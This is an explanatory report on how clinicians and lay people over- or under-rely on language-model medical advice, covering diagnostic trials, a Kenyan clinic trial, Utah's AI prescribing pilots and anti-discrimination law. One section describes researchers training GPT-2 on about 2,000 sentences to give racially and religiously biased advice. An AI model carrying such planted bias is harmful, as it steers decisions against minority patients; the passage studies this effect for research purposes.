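*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that measured this harm directly. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and deliberately inserted serious errors into the other group's.

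The errors affected three of the six cases, according to a newsletter by Patel. Doctors in the group exposed to errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% in the error-free group, and picked the right leading diagnosis 18.3 percentage points less often. Patel gives the difference in average scores as 14 points, which probably includes a statistical adjustment, since the raw difference is 11.6. If the whole 11.6-point loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

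Patel attributes the loss to "AI exposure", but both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of *wrong* advice. It had no group without advice, so some of the difference may have arisen because correct advice helped the first group, rather than because the errors harmed the second group's judgement.

Another experiment, cited in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, does separate these two effects. In this study of antidepressant prescribing, clinicians chose less accurately after incorrect AI recommendations than they did with no recommendation.

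### An instruction or a flag

The wording of the advice affects how readily people follow it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

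The researchers varied the man's race and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants decided without advice. The others got advice from GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained either to treat the men alike or to recommend the police more often for Black and Muslim men. About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to make the model biased. Some participants received the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a notice that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence.

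The results are odds ratios, where 1 means that the participants called the police equally often for both groups:

| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: Black v white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim v religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others: Black v white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others: Muslim v religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

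If clinicians sent the police to 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they sent the police to about 40% of Black men. Only the four odds ratios for the biased instruction differed significantly from 1. Clinicians showed no bias on their own but became biased when they were given a biased model's instructions, and their training did not clearly protect them.

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement, but the evidence for this is uneven. Among clinicians, the ratios for Black men (1.54 with the instruction and 1.12 with the flag) have confidence intervals that overlap a great deal, so the gap could well be due to chance. The gap for Muslim men is harder to attribute to chance. The strongest evidence is that, overall, the biased model's instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians did so (2.82), while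 its flag had no significant effect (0.87).

Clinicians who saw flags were also less influenced by good advice. When the model was unbiased, an instruction raised the odds of calling the police by a factor of 2.74, while a flag raised them by a factor of only 1.57. A hospital that replaces instructions with flags may therefore somewhat reduce overreliance on the model but increase underuse. Which problem is worse depends on how often the model is right and for which patients.

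A chatbot usually names a treatment and gives reasons for it, which is closer to an instruction than to a flag. A developer could instead have the model list the facts that matter for the choice and leave the decision to the doctor. But the experiment offered only two options and a one-line message, so it is uncertain whether its result would hold for a page of fluent medical prose.

### Does reliance depend on who the patient is?

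Adam and colleagues' unbiased model recommended sending the police equally often for every group, so it provides some evidence on whether clinicians more readily believe that recommendation about a Black man. If they did, they would have sent the police to Black men more often, but they did not (odds ratio 0.72, confidence interval 0.50 to 1.04). The chest pain trial also found no sign that doctors took more advice for one patient than for the other.

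Neither experiment measured whether people accept *wrong* advice more readily for one group of patients, which is the most dangerous kind of difference. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same wrong advice about two patients who differ only in race or sex. The doctors would have to be unaware of the study's purpose, as participants were in the chest pain trial. Adam and colleagues point out that their summaries stated the man's race explicitly, which may have made participants more cautious. Conveying his race through a voice or photograph might have produced a different result.

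Patients who use a chatbot without a doctor have nobody to correct its mistakes. The participants without medical expertise in the hotline experiment are an imperfect stand-in for these patients. A biased instruction multiplied their odds of calling the police by 3.82, compared with 2.82 for clinicians, though chance could explain the difference. These participants were deciding about a stranger, whereas people choosing for themselves know more about their own lives and have more to lose. That could make them either more careful or more willing to accept a reassuring answer.

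### Live use in Kenyan clinics

All these experiments used invented patients. The best evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes in the background and raise an alert if something looks wrong.

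In a first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All clinicians surveyed said it improved their care. Michigan Public (July 2026) reported that Njeri, a clinician who uses the tool, said she would otherwise have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist and perhaps surgery.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested in a randomised trial whether patients got better. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who had learned something from the tool in one visit would probably remember it in the next. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14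 days.

| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The group treated with the tool had slightly more failures, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The proportion of patients seen with the tool varied widely between clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. An unadjusted comparison therefore mixes the effect of the tool with differences between clinics. The adjusted result is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit, or a slight harm.

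The two studies are compatible because about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, and many errors do no harm that would appear within two weeks. The trial also found better documentation, with independent experts more likely to agree that the recorded treatment plan was appropriate (odds ratio 1.71). The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, refers to this kind of improvement.

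Written plans were better with the tool, but the trial's measures that more closely reflect whether care followed a guideline didn't improve. Among patients with a fever, officers with the tool handled antibiotics correctly for 42%, and those without it for 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. Officers with the tool were also no more likely to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

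The officers often didn't follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which involved good advice, since only 82 alerts were rated lower. This suggests that underuse was a much bigger problem than overreliance.

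Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the tool's effect varied with the patient's sex or age, but with only 196 treatment failures, they could have missed a considerable difference. Their analysis of patient groups didn't cover income or ethnicity, which account for many of the differences in models' own answers. The experts' review of alerts would be a more sensitive test, because researchers could use it to compare how often officers ignored good advice about women and about men.

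### An AI that prescribes in Utah

In Utah, an AI can now act before a doctor has seen its advice. The state began in January 2026 with prescription renewals, where a doctor has already chosen the treatment. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), from the Utah Department of Commerce, called the programme the first of its kind in the country. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

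On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health started a one-year pilot in which the AI chooses the treatment itself. It can prescribe from a short list of creams and other topical products for mild to moderate acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that patients pay $4.99 a month. They answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face, and the app calculates an acne severity score from the photographs. Severe or complex cases go to a human doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

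Physician review loosens in three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician checks each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy.
- In the second stage, the AI issues the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards. Sunil puts the end of this stage at the 500th prescription, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes it as covering about 500 more patients.
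- After that, physicians review only a sample.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Patients check in every week, and those who don't improve move to a clinician. Acne creams are a sensible place to begin, since a mistake will rarely be dangerous and the weekly check-in gives someone a chance to notice it.

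### How could Utah test for equal treatment?

Most of the audits of language models changed a few words in a written case. That wouldn't be enough here, because the app also judges a photograph. Inflamed skin usually looks red on a pale face but can look purple or brown on a dark one. A system trained mainly on pale faces might underestimate acne on dark skin and prescribe too weak a treatment or fail to refer a severe case. Digitally darkening a photograph wouldn't reproduce these differences faithfully, so auditors would need real photographs of patients with different skin tones.

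Dermatologists would have to grade the acne in each photograph and list the acceptable treatments. Auditors could then check whether the app undertreats or overtreats patients with some skin tones more often than others. They would also need to compare referrals to a doctor across skin tones. They could measure how much of the variation comes from the app's own inconsistency by sending the same patient's photographs twice, and in different lighting.

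As with valproate, some differences would be justified, because doctors usually avoid retinoids, a common type of acne cream, during pregnancy.

The physicians' reviews in the first stage can't replace such a test, partly because they cover too few patients. If ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin and the physicians approve all ten prescriptions, the true approval rate for such patients could still be as low as 69%. To reliably detect a drop from 95% approval in one group to 85% in another, auditors would need about 140 patients in each. The reviewers also know what the AI has recommended, and the trials with wrong advice suggest this will influence them. At least some of them should grade the photographs before they see its recommendation.

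Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told KSL that Nolla already sends the state monthly reports on things like the number of patients and any outcomes observed. Such totals can't show differences between groups unless the company breaks them down by skin tone, sex and age.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla share individual patients' data with outside auditors vetted by the state, provided that the data don't identify anyone. A photograph of a whole face identifies the patient, so auditors might have to use cropped images or get each patient's consent. The agreement also requires Nolla to label any advertisement for a product and disclose the business relationship behind it. This tells patients about the advertiser but wouldn't stop an advertisement from influencing the model.

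The result matters beyond acne, as KSL reports that the company is also exploring birth control. Fadul hopes to extend the programme to patients aged 13 and over. In the same round, Utah approved pilots for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

### Who has to check for discrimination?

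Nolla's agreement with Utah leaves in force every law it doesn't expressly waive. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Patients can therefore still sue over physical harm, but someone who gets a weaker cream than a patient with lighter skin is unlikely to find out.

Utah is now drafting permanent rules for medical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a proposal of 24 November 2026 that sorts systems by what they do before a clinician decides. An assistive system only makes suggestions. A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review", defined as a licensed provider evaluating the particular output for the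 particular patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, only the first stage of the acne pilot includes meaningful review. The draft has no bill number yet, and the state is still asking for comments.

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule under this section that covers "patient care decision support tools", including AI. The rule gave hospitals, doctors and other covered organisations until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

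That rule is better suited to a kidney equation with a box for race than to a language model, which has no fixed list of inputs and may pick up a patient's race from a name or a sentence in the notes. It also places the duty on care providers, not on the developer. A company that sells directly to patients and receives no federal money may not be covered at all.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts more of the burden on developers. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. Developers of high-risk AI must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices only from August 2027, so they don't yet apply in late 2026, and the European Commission proposed a further delay in November 2025. The duties also generally won't cover a general-purpose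 chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for medical use, even if millions of people ask it which medicines to take.
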